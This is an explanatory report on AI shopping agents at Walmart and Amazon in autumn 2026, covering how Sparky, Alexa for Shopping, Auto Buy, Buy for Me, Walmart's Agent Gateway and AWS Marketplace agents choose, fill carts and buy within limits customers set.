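# AI shopping agents at Amazon and Walmart in November 2026

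## What is an AI shopping agent, and what changed in autumn 2026?

An AI shopping agent is software that carries out steps of a purchase for someone, such as choosing products, filling a cart or paying. It runs on a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots like ChatGPT, so people can make requests in ordinary words. Unlike a chatbot, it does more than answer questions. The Straits Times' *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers* (2026) defines an agent as software that carries out multi-step tasks, such as searching for products, comparing prices and completing the purchase.

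Walmart and Amazon both run shopping agents. Walmart's is Sparky, which works in the company's app, website and stores. Amazon's is Alexa for Shopping, which searches for products, tracks prices and places orders for household customers. Amazon's cloud division also runs AWS Marketplace, where companies buy software, data and services, and agents can now do some of the buying. Walmart is building a separate entrance, the Agent Gateway, for other companies' agents.

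Retailers use "agent" for everything from a tool that suggests gifts to one that places orders nobody checks before they ship. It helps to sort these tools by how much they are allowed to do before a person has to step in.

### The four steps

Take a birthday present. An aunt wants something for a nephew who is turning nine and likes drawing, and she wants to spend less than $40. (The products and prices that follow are made up.)

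At the first step, the agent only recommends. The aunt describes the boy and her budget, and the agent suggests a pencil set at $31, a tracing pad at $36 and a case of markers at $24. *Walmart’s Sparky AI Shopping Agent Makes Holiday Magic Real* (Ohlemeier, 2026) reports that Sparky already suggests gifts based on a person's interests, hobbies, age range and budget. The aunt still decides which of the three to buy, if any, where to send it and how to pay. But the agent chooses the shortlist, so she will see only three products unless she looks for more, even though the store may stock two hundred drawing kits.

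The second step is cart building, in which the agent turns a request or a list into specific products and puts them in the cart. Suppose the aunt photographs a note that reads "drawing set, wrapping paper, card". The agent chooses the brands, sizes and prices, and she gets a cart with the $31 pencil set, $5 of paper and a $3 card. Rijo (2026) similarly writes in *Walmart's AI agent Sparky turns photos of handwritten lists into carts* that when a list says only "paper plates", Walmart's software increasingly determines which plates go in the basket. The aunt can swap the pencils, drop the paper or abandon the cart, and she makes the payment herself. She also sees the $39 total, which tax and delivery may well push past $40, and only she knows whether that matters. But it is easier to skip correcting a cart the agent has filled than to skip choosing the products herself.

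At the third step the agent also handles the checkout, but asks for approval first. It sends the aunt a message with the product, the price and the delivery date, and places the order once she says yes. Claude Duet, an agent that the AI company Anthropic released as a preview on 21 October, can buy things online this way, according to The Straits Times. The aunt only approves or rejects a finished order, so how well she decides depends on what the message includes. She wouldn't learn from "Pencil set, $39 with wrapping, arrives Friday" that the seller refuses returns.

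The fourth step is the delegated purchase, in which the agent buys with permission the person gave beforehand and nobody approves the individual order. The aunt might tell an agent in January to send each of her nephews and nieces a present under $40 in the week before their birthday. The order confirmation would then tell her what it had picked. She makes decisions before the purchase (which agent to use, how much it may spend, on what) and after it (whether to return the present, whether to withdraw the permission), but none while the agent is choosing and buying.

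Walmart lets customers choose between the third and fourth steps, at least for agents made by other companies. James (2026), in *Walmart welcomes external AI agents*, reports that shoppers can require approval for an agent's purchases or let it buy within a spending limit they set. Walmart gives $50, $100 and $200 as examples. Rijo (2026), in *Walmart lets AI agents buy within customer-set limits*, points out that Walmart has not said whether the limit applies per order, per day or per month. If a $100 limit applies per order, an agent could spend $195 in an afternoon by buying five $39 presents in separate orders, but if it applies per month, the agent would have to stop after two.

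A spending limit is also less precise than a budget. The aunt's "under $40" is an instruction to the agent, which may misread it or lose track of it. Her store account has a separate $50 limit, and the store can reject an order that exceeds it. A $47 present would therefore break her instruction but stay within the limit.

On AWS Marketplace, a business can set more specific limits by giving an agent a budget for certain products and writing rules for which purchases go to a person, according to *AWS Marketplace lets AI agents buy software autonomously* (Shao, 2026). Matt Yanchyshyn, the Amazon vice president in charge of the marketplace, told Shao that customers can require a human handoff for every purchase or let agents buy in some categories without approval. The steps are therefore permissions rather than types of agent. The same agent could start a monthly subscription on its own but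 need a signature for an annual contract.

### Who makes the agent

An in-house agent is one that a retailer runs in its own store, like Sparky or Alexa for Shopping. An outside agent comes from another company. The outside agent that drew the most attention in the autumn was Muse, which Meta, the owner of Facebook, launched in the United States and Canada in September 2026. Muse has been downloaded more than 10 million times, according to an analysis by the data firm Sensor Tower cited in the Straits Times. Another outside agent is the assistant in Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, launched its own always-on agents, called Dots, also in September.

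The distinction affects which products the aunt can choose from. An in-house agent can use the store's stock figures and her past orders, and it doesn't need anyone's permission to access the store's site. But it offers only what its store sells. Rijo points out that a photo search on Google can lead to any retailer, while the same photo in Sparky leads to a Walmart product. If another shop has the tracing pad for $6 less, the store has no obvious reason to have its agent mention it. An outside agent could in principle check five shops and buy from the cheapest.

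An agent can now put groceries in a cart and pay for them, but the retailer decides whether to admit it, as PYMNTS's *Walmart and Home Depot Set the Rules for AI Shoppers* (2026) notes. Walmart admits outside agents under certain conditions. Amazon blocked Muse in September, and users who tried it saw a notice that unauthorised agents violate the site's conditions of use.

The two categories describe an agent's relationship to a particular store, so the same agent can fall into both. Amazon's Buy for Me feature, for example, places orders on other brands' websites from inside the Amazon app. It is an in-house tool for Amazon but an outside agent for the brand whose site receives the order.

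### Two ways into a store

An outside agent can reach a store through the website that human customers use. It opens the site in a browser, reads the page from the underlying code or a picture of the screen, takes an action such as clicking or typing, then reads the result and repeats the process. To buy the pencil set, it has to search, open a result, choose a version, add it to the cart, sign in, and complete the delivery and payment pages. Any of these steps can go wrong. For example, a pop-up may cover the button, a redesign may have moved it, or a menu may default to a pack of two. Walmart, as quoted by Rijo, says browser shopping "can be slow and error-prone" and that agents may get stuck.

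Another problem, according to Walmart, is that an agent shopping through a browser signs in with the customer's own credentials, so the customer's order history mixes the agent's purchases with everyone else's in the household. The main advantage of the browser is that the store doesn't have to build anything. An agent that can use one store's website can try any other's, until that store blocks it.

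The alternative is an interface made for software. The store offers a fixed set of operations, such as searching the catalogue, checking stock or placing an order, and the agent calls on them directly. It might request drawing sets under $40 and receive a list of product numbers, prices and stock levels, with no page layout to misread. Walmart's Agent Gateway works like this. KSL's *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers* describes it as a platform through which ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Muse can connect to the systems of Walmart and its warehouse chain Sam's Club, search for products and complete purchases. However, this makes the agent dependent on the store, which chooses which operations exist and who may use them. The agent cannot reach parts of the shop that the interface leaves out.

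The Gateway uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI systems to outside services and tools, which Anthropic published in November 2024. If every assistant needed a custom connection to every shop, five assistants and twenty shops would need a hundred connections. With a shared standard, each assistant and each shop implements it once, for a total of twenty-five implementations.

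A shop that uses MCP runs a program called a server, which holds a list of tools. Each tool has a name, a plain-language description and the inputs it needs. A product search tool, for example, might take a few keywords and a maximum price. The assistant fetches the list of tools when it connects. When the aunt asks for her present, the language model reads the descriptions, selects the search tool and fills in "drawing set" and "40". The server runs the search and sends back the results, which the model uses to decide what to do next, such as calling a second tool that adds an item to the cart.

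MCP sets the format of these messages and little else about the sale. The retailer and the customer decide whether the shop offers a checkout tool, which assistants can connect, and how much an agent may spend. This is why Walmart announced terms and spending controls together with its Gateway.

### October and November 2026

Buying through an outside assistant was not a new idea in the autumn of 2026. In October of the previous year Walmart (2025) had announced a partnership with OpenAI under which customers would soon be able to buy its goods inside ChatGPT. The in-house agents had further to go. In the same month Walmart (2025) presented Sparky as a source of in-stock recommendations, festive recipes and gift ideas, which is the first of the four steps. Then, within about a month, both companies announced a run of changes:

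- 21 October: Walmart's *Making It Possible for Agents to Shop on Behalf of Customers* (2026) introduced the Agent Gateway, a set of terms for outside agents, and Agent Profiles. A profile is a separate identity for one outside agent inside a customer's account, with its own permissions and order history. Walmart promised the profiles within the next month, and the Gateway began as an invitation-only programme.
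- 30 October: Walmart announced six new features for Sparky in the United States, among them the one that turns a photographed or digital list into a cart. Wider coverage followed in early November, including Silberstein (2026), in *Walmart ramps up Sparky features in time for the holidays*, on 5 November. Sparky also reached Canada on 30 October, more than a year after its American launch, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Walmart Canada launches AI shopping assistant Sparky* (2026).
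- 6 November: Amazon said that US customers would be able to shop with Alexa for Shopping by text message, and have it complete purchases for them. It started with a small group of invited customers and planned a broader launch in the following weeks, as KSEV Radio's *Amazon rolls out text-based shopping through Alexa* (2026) reports.
- 12 November: Amazon launched Alexa for Shopping in Canada and Japan.
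- 19 November: Shao reported that AWS Marketplace was rolling out tools with which companies can authorise agents to buy software within a budget.

Several of these were not yet available to most customers when they were announced, and Walmart published no usage figures with the Sparky features. David Bellinger, an analyst at the bank Mizuho, still called purchases by agents "experimental" in October, though he thought backing from top management was "making this into a real thing".

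Walmart and Amazon also differ in which agents can complete a purchase. Walmart's Sparky list feature fills a cart, which the shopper then pays for, but under the terms of 21 October, Walmart will allow outside agents to buy without approval of each order. In Amazon's consumer store, the company's own assistant can complete a purchase, while Muse cannot access the store.

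## How does Walmart's Sparky turn a wish list into a cart?

When Walmart added Sparky to its app in June 2025, the assistant mostly answered questions, and customers still filled their own carts. They could ask it to find items, compare products or sum up reviews, according to Walmart's *The Future of Shopping Is Agentic. Meet Sparky* (2025). They could also ask which sports teams were playing that night and get help finding the right jersey, or ask about the weather at the beach and get a suggested outfit.

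Walmart had been filling carts from customers' text messages since 2022, using a service described in its *Text to Shop* (2022). The service had access to customers' accounts, so it could identify the items they usually ordered. That helps a household that has run out of its regular protein powder, but past orders are little help in choosing a present for a nephew. In October 2024, Walmart was expanding a trial of a shopping assistant built on generative AI, one of a set of tools for finding gifts (Walmart, 2024).

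After launching Sparky, Walmart added features that help customers fill their carts. In October 2025 it added party planning, in which the customer names the occasion and Sparky lists what to buy, from decorations to champagne. On 30 October 2026, Walmart announced six features in a post titled "Sparky Makes Holiday Magic Real". According to Rijo, the feature Walmart describes most enthusiastically works from a list the customer has already written.

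### Reading the list

The customer photographs a handwritten list, or exports a digital one from the Notes app, and gives it to Sparky. In the version of the post that Ohlemeier reprinted, Walmart explains little of what happens next beyond "watch Sparky do all the work". But Walmart also published a sample result with Sparky's reply, and most of the steps can be inferred from that.

Sparky first has to turn the picture into text. Language models that accept images can usually read handwriting, but a 1 may look like a 7, and a crossed-out line may mean that somebody has already bought the item. On a party list, "cards" could mean playing cards or invitations. Exporting the list from the Notes app avoids the handwriting problem but not this ambiguity.

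Sparky then chooses a product for each line of the list, whereas a customer using ordinary search would type "paper plates" and choose from a page of results. Sparky narrows the choice using the customer's past purchases and what their usual store has in stock.

### The $64.21 example

In Walmart's example, Sparky turned a holiday to-do list into nine items totaling $64.21, starting with a $16.99 set of 100 Christmas paper plates and napkins. Rijo quotes Sparky's four-sentence reply, which begins by stating that Sparky has matched the list "item by item". The next sentence is "The Glad trash bags you've bought before are out of stock right now." The reply then names the customer's usual store, a Walmart Supercenter in Rogers, and ends with "I recommended options for items you haven't purchased before."

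The warning about the trash bags shows how Sparky uses purchase history. Whether the customer wrote "Glad" or only "trash bags", Sparky looked for a particular product because it was in the customer's past orders. This is sensible for household goods, since most people who liked their last trash bags want the same ones again. It works less well if the last purchase was a mistake or somebody else in the household made it.

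Stock differs from store to store, so Sparky also needs the customer's store location. "Out of stock" here probably refers to the Rogers store, and another branch a few miles away might have had the bags. Someone spending Christmas in another state would need to change the store before relying on the cart.

Sparky's reply reports the shortage without mentioning a replacement. Walmart has had software for choosing replacements for years. *How Walmart is Using A.I. To Make Smarter Substitutions* (Venkatesan, 2021) describes how the company used AI to help customers, and the staff who collect their online orders, choose the best substitute for a sold-out item. Many people would accept another brand of trash bag, but if Sparky added none to the cart, a customer who skims the reply will end up without any.

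The items in the last sentence of the reply are the most worth checking, because Sparky had no earlier purchases to go by for them and relied on the wording of the list and its own recommendation.

Mohanbir Sawhney of the Kellogg School of Management, who has written a case study on Sparky, describes it as working across Walmart's catalogue, inventory, pricing and fulfilment systems. In this reply, the $64.21 total depends on the pricing system, and the warning about the trash bags depends on the inventory system. A language model alone could not have produced the reply, because it would have no data on whether a store in Rogers had the bags that day.

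Less is known about the models behind Sparky. Digital Commerce 360 reported at launch that they were large language models tailored to retail. Walmart also mentions "multi-agent orchestration" and "fallback handling". In software generally, orchestration means that one program divides a request among several specialised ones, so one might read the photograph while another searches the catalogue. Fallback handling is what the system does when one of them fails. For instance, Sparky might ask the customer to type a line it could not read.

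These descriptions don't include how often Sparky picks the right product, which matters more for a list than for a single request. If it were right on 95% of lines (an invented figure) and mistakes were independent, it would get all nine lines right only about 63% of the time. Even at 99% per line, about 9% of carts would contain an error.

### How much the list leaves open

A customer who writes "Glad trash bags" on a list has already chosen the brand. Sparky still has to choose the bag size and the number in the box, but the customer's last order will usually show both. The customer can also spot a mistake easily, because they know what their usual box looks like.

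When a customer lists only "paper plates", Sparky has to choose the brand, size, pattern and number, and whether to buy a set that includes napkins. If the list in Walmart's example gave no more detail than that, Sparky chose both the Christmas design and the quantity of a hundred. A plain pack at, say, $6 would also have matched the list and cut the total by $10.99, or 17%. The larger set might suit someone expecting thirty relatives, but not someone who needed a few plates for leftovers. Brands have an interest in which products Sparky picks, and Walmart has not said whether any of the picks are paid advertisements.

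A child's wish list is harder still, because the child isn't the person paying. Suppose the nephew who likes drawing writes to Santa for "drawing stuff, Lego and a puppy", and his aunt photographs the letter. "Drawing stuff" could be a $4 pad or a $60 case of markers (both prices are made up). "Lego" could be anything from a small car to a castle that takes a weekend to build. His aunt's purchase history doesn't help much, because it mostly shows what she buys for herself, and if it includes last year's present, he already has that.

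The right choice depends on the child's age, what he already owns and how much the aunt wants to spend, but the letter includes none of this. Unless she adds it, Sparky has to guess. For the puppy, Sparky might add a soft toy or leave the item out, and the aunt would want to know which before Christmas.

### Recipes, stains and flashing shelf labels

Silberstein reports that Sparky can also create a recipe, add its ingredients to the cart, and suggest healthier ingredients for a customer's favourite recipes. A customer who asks for dinner for six therefore lets Sparky choose both the dish and the brands of its ingredients. If the customer asks for a healthier version, Sparky also has to decide what counts as healthier, because the substitute with the least sugar may not be the one with the least salt.

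Sparky can also respond to a photograph of a problem. In Walmart's example, a customer uploads a picture of a knitted sweater and asks for help with a hot chocolate stain. According to Rijo, Sparky first recommends using a colour-safe spray and then a gentle detergent, with a warning to test the spray on a hidden spot because the red and green yarn could bleed. It then shows products under the heading "Stain Remover - Sparky's Picks". The advice is useful even to someone who already has a suitable spray. Customers can also upload a picture of an outfit or a decorated room that they want to copy.

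The shelf-label feature, "Shop to Light", helps customers in a store find a product by making its shelf label flash. This saves them a search along the shelf and leads them past the neighbouring products to the one they selected in the app. Customers could already save gift ideas in the Walmart app and have it sort them by aisle, which Walmart announced in October 2025. Silberstein notes that Shop to Light first appeared in the Walmart app in October 2026, before Walmart added it to Sparky.

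The sixth addition is conversation in Spanish and French.

### Where the customer takes over

None of the six features pays for anything, so the customer still has to review the cart and check out. In March 2026, Walmart was moving to put Sparky inside ChatGPT and Gemini, but customers who browsed there would still check out on Walmart's own site, according to Axios' *Retailers split on AI checkout options amid mixed results* (2026).

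Walmart writes that Sparky supports customers "seamlessly from discovery through checkout", which could mean anything from showing the payment page to placing the order. The list feature has a smaller ambiguity. Walmart advertises a "Ready to Go Shopping Cart", but in its sample reply, Sparky calls the result a "shopping list", so the customer may have to tap once more to move the items into the cart.

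In its June 2025 launch post, Walmart promised much more than Sparky could do at the time. The table compares those promises with what Walmart had announced by 30 October 2026.

| Promise in June 2025 | Announced by 30 October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Meal plans, with ingredients added to the cart | Recipes, with ingredients added to the cart |
| Party planning within a budget | Party shopping lists, since October 2025 |
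| Repair instructions, with the tools ordered for same-day delivery | Advice and product recommendations from a photograph; the customer places the order |
| Understanding images, audio and video | Images; voice due across the chain by the end of the year; video not among the six features |
| Automatic reordering of household essentials | Not among the six features |
| Booking services | Not among the six features |

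Of the features Walmart has promised for Sparky, it has made the most progress on those that produce a list or fill a cart. Automatic reordering would go further because Sparky would buy items on the shopper's behalf, which Walmart also plans to let outside agents do.

### Canada, Mexico and voice

US customers could use the new features as soon as Walmart announced them, and the company was also extending Sparky to US Sam's Club members. The Mexican and Canadian versions are newer.

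Walmart launched Sparky in Mexico in September 2026. *Walmart cambia la forma de hacer el super y lanza Sparky* (Echeverría, 2026) reports that customers there can search by need, occasion, preference and budget. Sparky can also suggest alternatives and add products directly to the cart, according to *¡Es OFICIAL! Walmart integra la IA para hacer la despensa por ti* (ejecentral, 2026). Its first big test was El Fin Irresistible, Walmart's sales event during Mexico's November discount season. *Más allá de los descuentos, Walmart ensaya en El Fin Irresistible* (Echeverría, 2026) reports that Walmart wanted Sparky to help people discover products and to make higher-value purchases easier. Walmart credits Sparky with a 40% increase in basket size, according to *AI shopping agent drives 40% larger baskets, Walmart reveals* (Best, 2026).

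Walmart launched Sparky in Canada on 29 October, a day before it announced the six features in the United States. Sparky is available across Canada in English and French, through the website and the app. A customer can describe a holiday dinner and get help making a list within a budget. But Rivett (2026), in *Walmart Brings Sparky AI Shopping Assistant to Canada*, notes that the initial version did not include shopping from images or recipe ideas, though Walmart plans to add them. A Canadian with a handwritten list would presumably have had to type it out.

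When Walmart announced the features, it invited customers to "type, talk or share an image", but added in a footnote that voice was "expected to launch chainwide by the end of the year". Some customers may have had voice earlier, because a summary of the *Walmart Privacy Notice* (2026) from August already refers to a microphone button within Sparky. When a customer uses the button, Walmart receives a text transcription of the conversation, and it does not use the voice data for biometric analysis.

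## What can Amazon's own assistant do for household shoppers?

Amazon's assistant can fill a cart and place orders, and under one kind of instruction it orders without asking the customer again. Walmart's assistant, Sparky, fills a cart but leaves the payment to the customer. Amazon launched its assistant in February 2024 as Rufus, a chatbot that suggested products and summarized reviews. By the end of 2025, Rufus could also fill a cart, read a handwritten list and buy a product once its price had fallen far enough.

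Amazon was also running Alexa+, the newer version of the voice assistant in its Echo speakers. On 13 May 2026, the company merged the two in the United States under the name Alexa for Shopping, the technology news site GeekWire reported.

### What changed in May 2026

The largest addition was shared memory. Amazon gives the example of a parent who talks through science fair ideas with an Echo speaker and settles on a homemade volcano. The next day the parent opens the shopping app, asks for supplies for "my science fair project that we talked about", and gets supplies for a volcano. In another Amazon example, a customer tells the Echo that a nephew turns five on 29 July, and two weeks before the birthday the app suggests presents that suit his age and will arrive in time.

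Details stored by Alexa carry over to the shopping app, so an aunt whose nephew likes drawing would not have to describe him every year. But if Alexa has stored the wrong age for him, the app will suggest presents for a child of that age. Customers can ask the assistant what it knows about them and correct it. According to Amazon's help page *About Alexa for Shopping*, the assistant keeps its context for the profile that is logged in, so people who share a profile also share its memory.

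Amazon also put the assistant in its shopping search bar. Bloomberg's *Amazon Puts Alexa Inside the Shopping Search Bar in AI Push* (2026) reports that customers used to have to click an icon to start Rufus, but the new assistant answers some searches by default. Axios' *Amazon pushes Alexa+ deeper into AI-powered shopping* (2026) notes that customers don't need an Echo or a subscription to Prime, Amazon's paid membership, to use it.

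MediaPost's *Amazon Shifts Strategy, Replaces Rufus With Alexa Shopping Agent* describes the change from Rufus to Alexa as mostly one of branding and interface, with Rufus technology still running parts of the service. That fits the purchasing functions, nearly all of which are older than the new name. Reviewers at Techlicious, a consumer technology site, had not found Rufus particularly useful when they tested it.

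### Advice and price history

At the first step of delegation, the assistant compares products side by side, writes shopping guides and puts AI-generated summaries above search results. The customer asks a question or selects the products to compare, and the assistant doesn't place an order.

Price history is probably the most useful of these functions, because shoppers can use it to check whether a sale price is lower than usual. Rufus showed prices for the past 30 and 90 days, and Alexa for Shopping extends this to a year. In a hypothetical example, a case of markers is listed at $24 beside a crossed-out price of $30. If the chart shows that the markers have cost $24 since February, the shopper has no reason to hurry.

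A shopper can also set a price alert and decide whether to buy when it arrives, which is the third step, checkout with approval. In Amazon's example, an Echo announces that a laptop has dropped to the customer's target price, and the customer tells Alexa to buy it.

### Filling the cart

A customer can ask for "my favorite protein bars" or "my frequently ordered cleaning products", and the assistant finds them among past orders and adds them to the cart. It also accepts a photograph of a handwritten list, a feature Amazon offered on iPhones in 2025, about a year before Walmart announced it for Sparky. If an item is unavailable when a customer reorders, the assistant suggests alternatives, whereas Sparky's sample reply about the trash bags included none.

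The May launch added Scheduled Actions, which repeat a task or run it when a condition is met. A customer might ask the assistant to add healthy children's snacks to the cart every month. One of Amazon's sample instructions is to add a sunscreen if its price drops to $10 and the customer hasn't bought it in the last two months.

With all of these, the customer reviews the cart and checks out. Customers can therefore remove a bad choice of snacks before paying if they notice it in time. But someone who schedules dog food and assumes it will arrive may run out while it is still in the cart.

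The customer can place the order by voice. Amazon's help page *Shopping with Alexa+* lists "Buy [item] now", "Check out my cart" and "Cancel my order" among the commands that Alexa+ accepts. The spoken command counts as the customer's approval. On an Echo with a screen, the customer can look through the cart first, but on one without a screen, saying "check out my cart" may mean buying products without anyone having looked at them or their prices.

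### Buying at a target price

Customers can delegate a purchase in Amazon's consumer store through Auto Buy. The customer picks a product and gives an instruction such as "Purchase this t-shirt when it's $15 or less", or asks for a percentage off. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Amazon Rufus price alerts*, a December 2025 guide, the customer sets up an ordinary price alert and then ticks an Auto Buy box on the review screen. The software checks the price every 30 minutes and places the order when the price reaches the target.

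Amazon set out the terms for Auto Buy, then limited to Prime members, while the assistant was still called Rufus. Auto Buy sends the order to the customer's default address and charges the default payment method. The customer gets a notification and can cancel free of charge within 24 hours. A request stays active for six months unless the customer withdraws it. Techlicious adds that Auto Buy works only on items shipped from Amazon's own warehouses.

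Nobody approves the individual order, but the customer has already chosen the product and set a maximum price, so the agent decides only when to buy. With a Scheduled Action, the assistant may choose the snacks, but the customer pays for them. The aunt's standing order for "a present under $40" would require the assistant to both choose a product and pay for it unasked, which Amazon allows in neither case.

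Auto Buy can still go wrong. Suppose the aunt asks it to buy the $31 pencil set at $25, but gives up waiting in the second month and buys the set in a shop. In the fifth month the price falls overnight, and Amazon sends a second set to her own home, her default address. She has a day to notice the message. If the price never reaches $25, the request lapses after six months, possibly after the birthday.

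Amazon says that Auto Buy customers save an average of 20% per purchase. The aunt would save 19% if her order went through at $25. But the average leaves out requests that never led to a purchase, and customers choose their own target prices, so it mainly reflects the discounts people request and get. It doesn't show whether they would have found the same price by checking occasionally.

### The additions of October and November

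Amazon updated its list of the assistant's functions on 29 October 2026. The assistant now handles more than 100 everyday actions, many of them for managing an account. It can organise grocery lists and baby registries, check a gift card balance, track a refund or change delivery instructions. Another function, "Update Me When", monitors Amazon and the web for news, such as a new board game or a new season of a television series, and sends a notification.

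The assistant affects spending most directly by letting customers control Subscribe & Save, Amazon's repeat-delivery programme. Customers can say "Skip my next Subscribe & Save delivery" or "Change my delivery to every three months". These orders already shipped without approval each time before the assistant existed, but now a misinterpreted request could change every later delivery. If the assistant set deliveries to every three weeks instead of every three months, a household would get about 17 a year instead of four.

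Customers can also tell the assistant, "I have an unrecognized charge on my account." Some of these charges may be for Auto Buy orders they forgot.

Amazon added text ordering to Alexa for Shopping on 6 November, by invitation only and in the United States. According to EconoTimes' *Amazon Adds Text Ordering to Alexa for Shopping in U.S. Rollout* (2026), an invited customer accepts Amazon's terms, links a phone number and gets a contact called "Alexa Shopping". The customer can then send requests as ordinary text messages, and the assistant keeps the same preferences and conversation history as in the app.

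*Amazon debuts text-to-shop AI agent feature* (James, 2026) reports that customers can text the assistant to reorder products, track prices, or add a recipe's ingredients to a cart by sending a photo of it. The assistant can also complete the purchase. It isn't clear what the customer has to confirm first, and this determines whether a text order belongs at the third step or the fourth. Replying "yes" to a message with the product, the total and the address would approve a particular order. Texting "get me more coffee" and then getting a receipt would leave the choice of brand, size and price to the assistant.

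A text message also has less room than a page of search results, so most customers will presumably choose from the few products the assistant sends. These can include sponsored products, according to 98.3 The KEY's *Amazon Rolls Out New AI Shopping Agent*, a radio station's summary of GeekWire's reporting.

Amazon soon offered customers $5 off their first order by text, according to *Alexa Shopping via Text Offer* (sarcasmogratis, 2026), a 17 November post on the bargain-hunting forum Slickdeals.

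This section describes the functions Amazon offers its American customers. The versions launched in Canada and Japan in November may not include all of them.

### Buying from other companies' websites

Amazon's assistant can also buy things that Amazon doesn't sell. In February 2025 the company introduced Shop Direct, which shows products from other shops' websites among Amazon's own search results. Some of these listings send the customer to the shop's site. Since April 2025, others have had a "Buy for Me" button that tells Amazon's agent to place the order on that site.

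When a customer taps the button, an Amazon checkout page opens. As Amazon described it at launch, the customer confirms the delivery address, taxes, shipping fees and payment method. The agent then completes the checkout on the brand's website with the customer's name, address and payment details, which Amazon passes on in encrypted form. The brand emails a confirmation, and the customer can follow the order in a separate tab of the Amazon app. Amazon says it cannot see any other orders the customer has placed with that brand.

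The customer confirms each order, so this is the third step again. Less obviously, the brand handles delivery, returns and customer service. If the aunt buys a sketchbook this way and the nephew already has it, she must ask a shop whose website she has never visited to take it back. Auto Buy's free 24-hour cancellation applies to orders that Amazon fulfils itself.

When the assistant was still called Rufus, Amazon reported that the feature had grown from 65,000 products at launch to more than half a million. In early 2026, Amazon was still testing Shop Direct and Buy for Me with some American users, according to Bizcommunity, a business news site. Amazon's 29 October update still listed Buy for Me as a function for "eligible products", and customers who order by text can also see Shop Direct products.

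### Shops that Amazon listed without asking

Many of the shops behind those products had not agreed to take part. In January 2026, the trade publication Modern Retail (2026) spoke to small business owner Angie Chua and four other merchants who were upset that Amazon had listed their products on its site without permission. ConsumerAffairs' *Small business owner says Amazon listed its products without consent* reports that Chua found her shop's entire catalogue there, including products it no longer sold.

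Amanda Stewart, founder of the children's clothing brand Mochi Kids, saw a video Chua had posted about this, searched for her own products and found 4,000 of them. According to the technology site The Decoder, Stewart had received around 16 Buy for Me orders since November. That is very few orders for so many listings, and handling a few mistaken ones could easily take a small shop more time than the rest were worth.

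BusinessCloud, citing the Financial Times, reports that two sellers received orders for items that were out of stock, wrongly priced or mislabelled, and that customers then complained to them. The likely cause is that Amazon works from a copy of each shop's catalogue. If a shop marks a notebook as sold out on its own website, Amazon's listing stays wrong until Amazon copies the page again.

Other objections would remain even if every listing were correct. GeekWire reports that some brands learned of the programme only when they received strange orders from email addresses linked to Amazon, and that some object on principle to Amazon coming between them and their customers. A shop quoted in Value Added Resource's *Amazon’s “Buy For Me” Agentic AI Sparks Backlash* complained that Amazon used AI images that weren't the shop's own, and that the shop couldn't tell which of its orders had come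 through Amazon.

More than 180 small businesses have reported that Amazon listed them without consent, according to IBTimes UK's *Amazon's AI Hypocrisy*. These businesses came forward themselves, so the number doesn't measure what share of the listed shops object. Others may welcome the extra sales or not know that Amazon lists them.

Amazon replied that it was testing both programmes, that they help customers find products and bring businesses additional sales, and that feedback had been positive. It told Modern Retail that businesses can opt out by email at any time and that it removes them promptly. The shop quoted by Value Added Resource had written, "We can't opt out." Both statements may be true, since the shop may not have known about the email option. Amazon did not dispute the central complaint. In ConsumerAffairs' paraphrase, it acknowledged that it had "proactively introduced"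 certain shops, which means it listed them and left it to them to object afterwards.

Several of the reports set this beside Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, whose agent shops on Amazon without Amazon's permission.

### How many people use it

More than 400 million customers used the assistant in the twelve months to 30 September 2026, according to EconoTimes, which cites Amazon's third-quarter earnings release. Amazon had earlier counted 250 million for 2025 up to the autumn and more than 300 million for the whole year. The latest total is about a third higher than the 2025 total, though both include October to December 2025.

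Amazon's posts with the two earlier figures do not define a user, and EconoTimes gives no definition for the third. The number could mean people who held a conversation with the assistant, or it could include anyone who opened it once by accident. For more than seven months of the period, customers had to open Rufus on purpose, but after the change in May an ordinary search could bring up an answer from the assistant. If Amazon counts those answers as use, some of the 400 million may not know they have used it.

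The same doubt applies to Amazon's figure for interactions, which grew by 570% in a year. Some of the growth could come from searches that people would have typed anyway and that now produce an AI answer, though people may well be asking the assistant more questions too. Neither figure counts purchases, and the earnings release had no separate number for text ordering, which had not yet begun.

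## How do AI agents buy for companies on Amazon?

Since November 2026, companies have been able to let AI agents buy certain software and data on AWS Marketplace without anyone approving the order. The agent has to stay within a spending limit and can only buy from sellers who have adapted their products for this kind of purchase. For other products on the marketplace, an agent can do much of the choosing and ordering, but a person confirms the purchase.

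The November announcement covers only AWS Marketplace, the store of Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS). Amazon also runs Amazon Business, which sells organisations physical goods such as office and maintenance supplies.

### How a company buys software without an agent

Several people have to agree before a company buys a product, because the person who wants it usually isn't the one who pays for it or the one who answers for it if it leaks customers' addresses. Suppose a chain of garden centres wants a website where customers can log in and see their orders. A product manager asks for a sign-in service, and someone compares three or four. The security team checks how each vendor protects passwords, and a lawyer reads the contract. Once a budget holder accepts the cost, the finance department issues a purchase order, a numbered document that commits the company to the purchase.

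AWS Marketplace already fits into this process. As AWS's *Procurement System Integration* explains, an employee's request can go from the marketplace to Coupa or SAP Ariba, which companies use to manage purchasing. Colleagues approve it there, and the subscription starts once AWS receives the purchase order. AWS also lets companies control which employees may subscribe to products and limit their choices to a "Private Marketplace". Administrators can require a purchase order number before anyone subscribes, and can vary the requirement by type of offer, according to AWS's *Configuring organizational procurement settings*.

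In an interview for *AWS Marketplace Lets AI Agents Buy Software* (Haranas, 2026), AWS vice president Julia Chen says the security review alone typically takes eight to ten weeks. If the garden centres only want to try a sign-in service for a month, the review could take twice as long as the trial.

### What the agents do at each stage

Much of the November update extends agent mode, the marketplace's conversational interface. When AWS (2025) introduced it, buyers could describe what they needed, upload a requirements document and compare products side by side. They could then start a purchase or download a proposal to show to colleagues.

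Buyers can now start with a business problem rather than a product. Yanchyshyn told Shao that people have stopped searching with keywords such as "database" and instead describe what they want to build. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *AWS Marketplace adds AI buying tools & data category* that agent mode asks questions to turn that description into requirements. It might ask the garden centres how many customers they expect and whether staff need separate accounts. The answers matter because a requirement added by mistake can rule out good products. If the agent decides that the site needs fingerprint login, a cheaper service without it may never reach the shortlist.

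Agent mode then recommends software, data, professional services or a combination of them. It can also recommend other AI agents, which the marketplace has sold in their own category since July 2025. *Software growth* (Albertson, 2026) reports that the category had more than 3,400 listings a year later. Alongside the products, buyers now see "partner perspectives", in which firms that work with AWS explain how a product suits a particular use. Customer case studies support these, but the firms write them partly to advertise their expertise.

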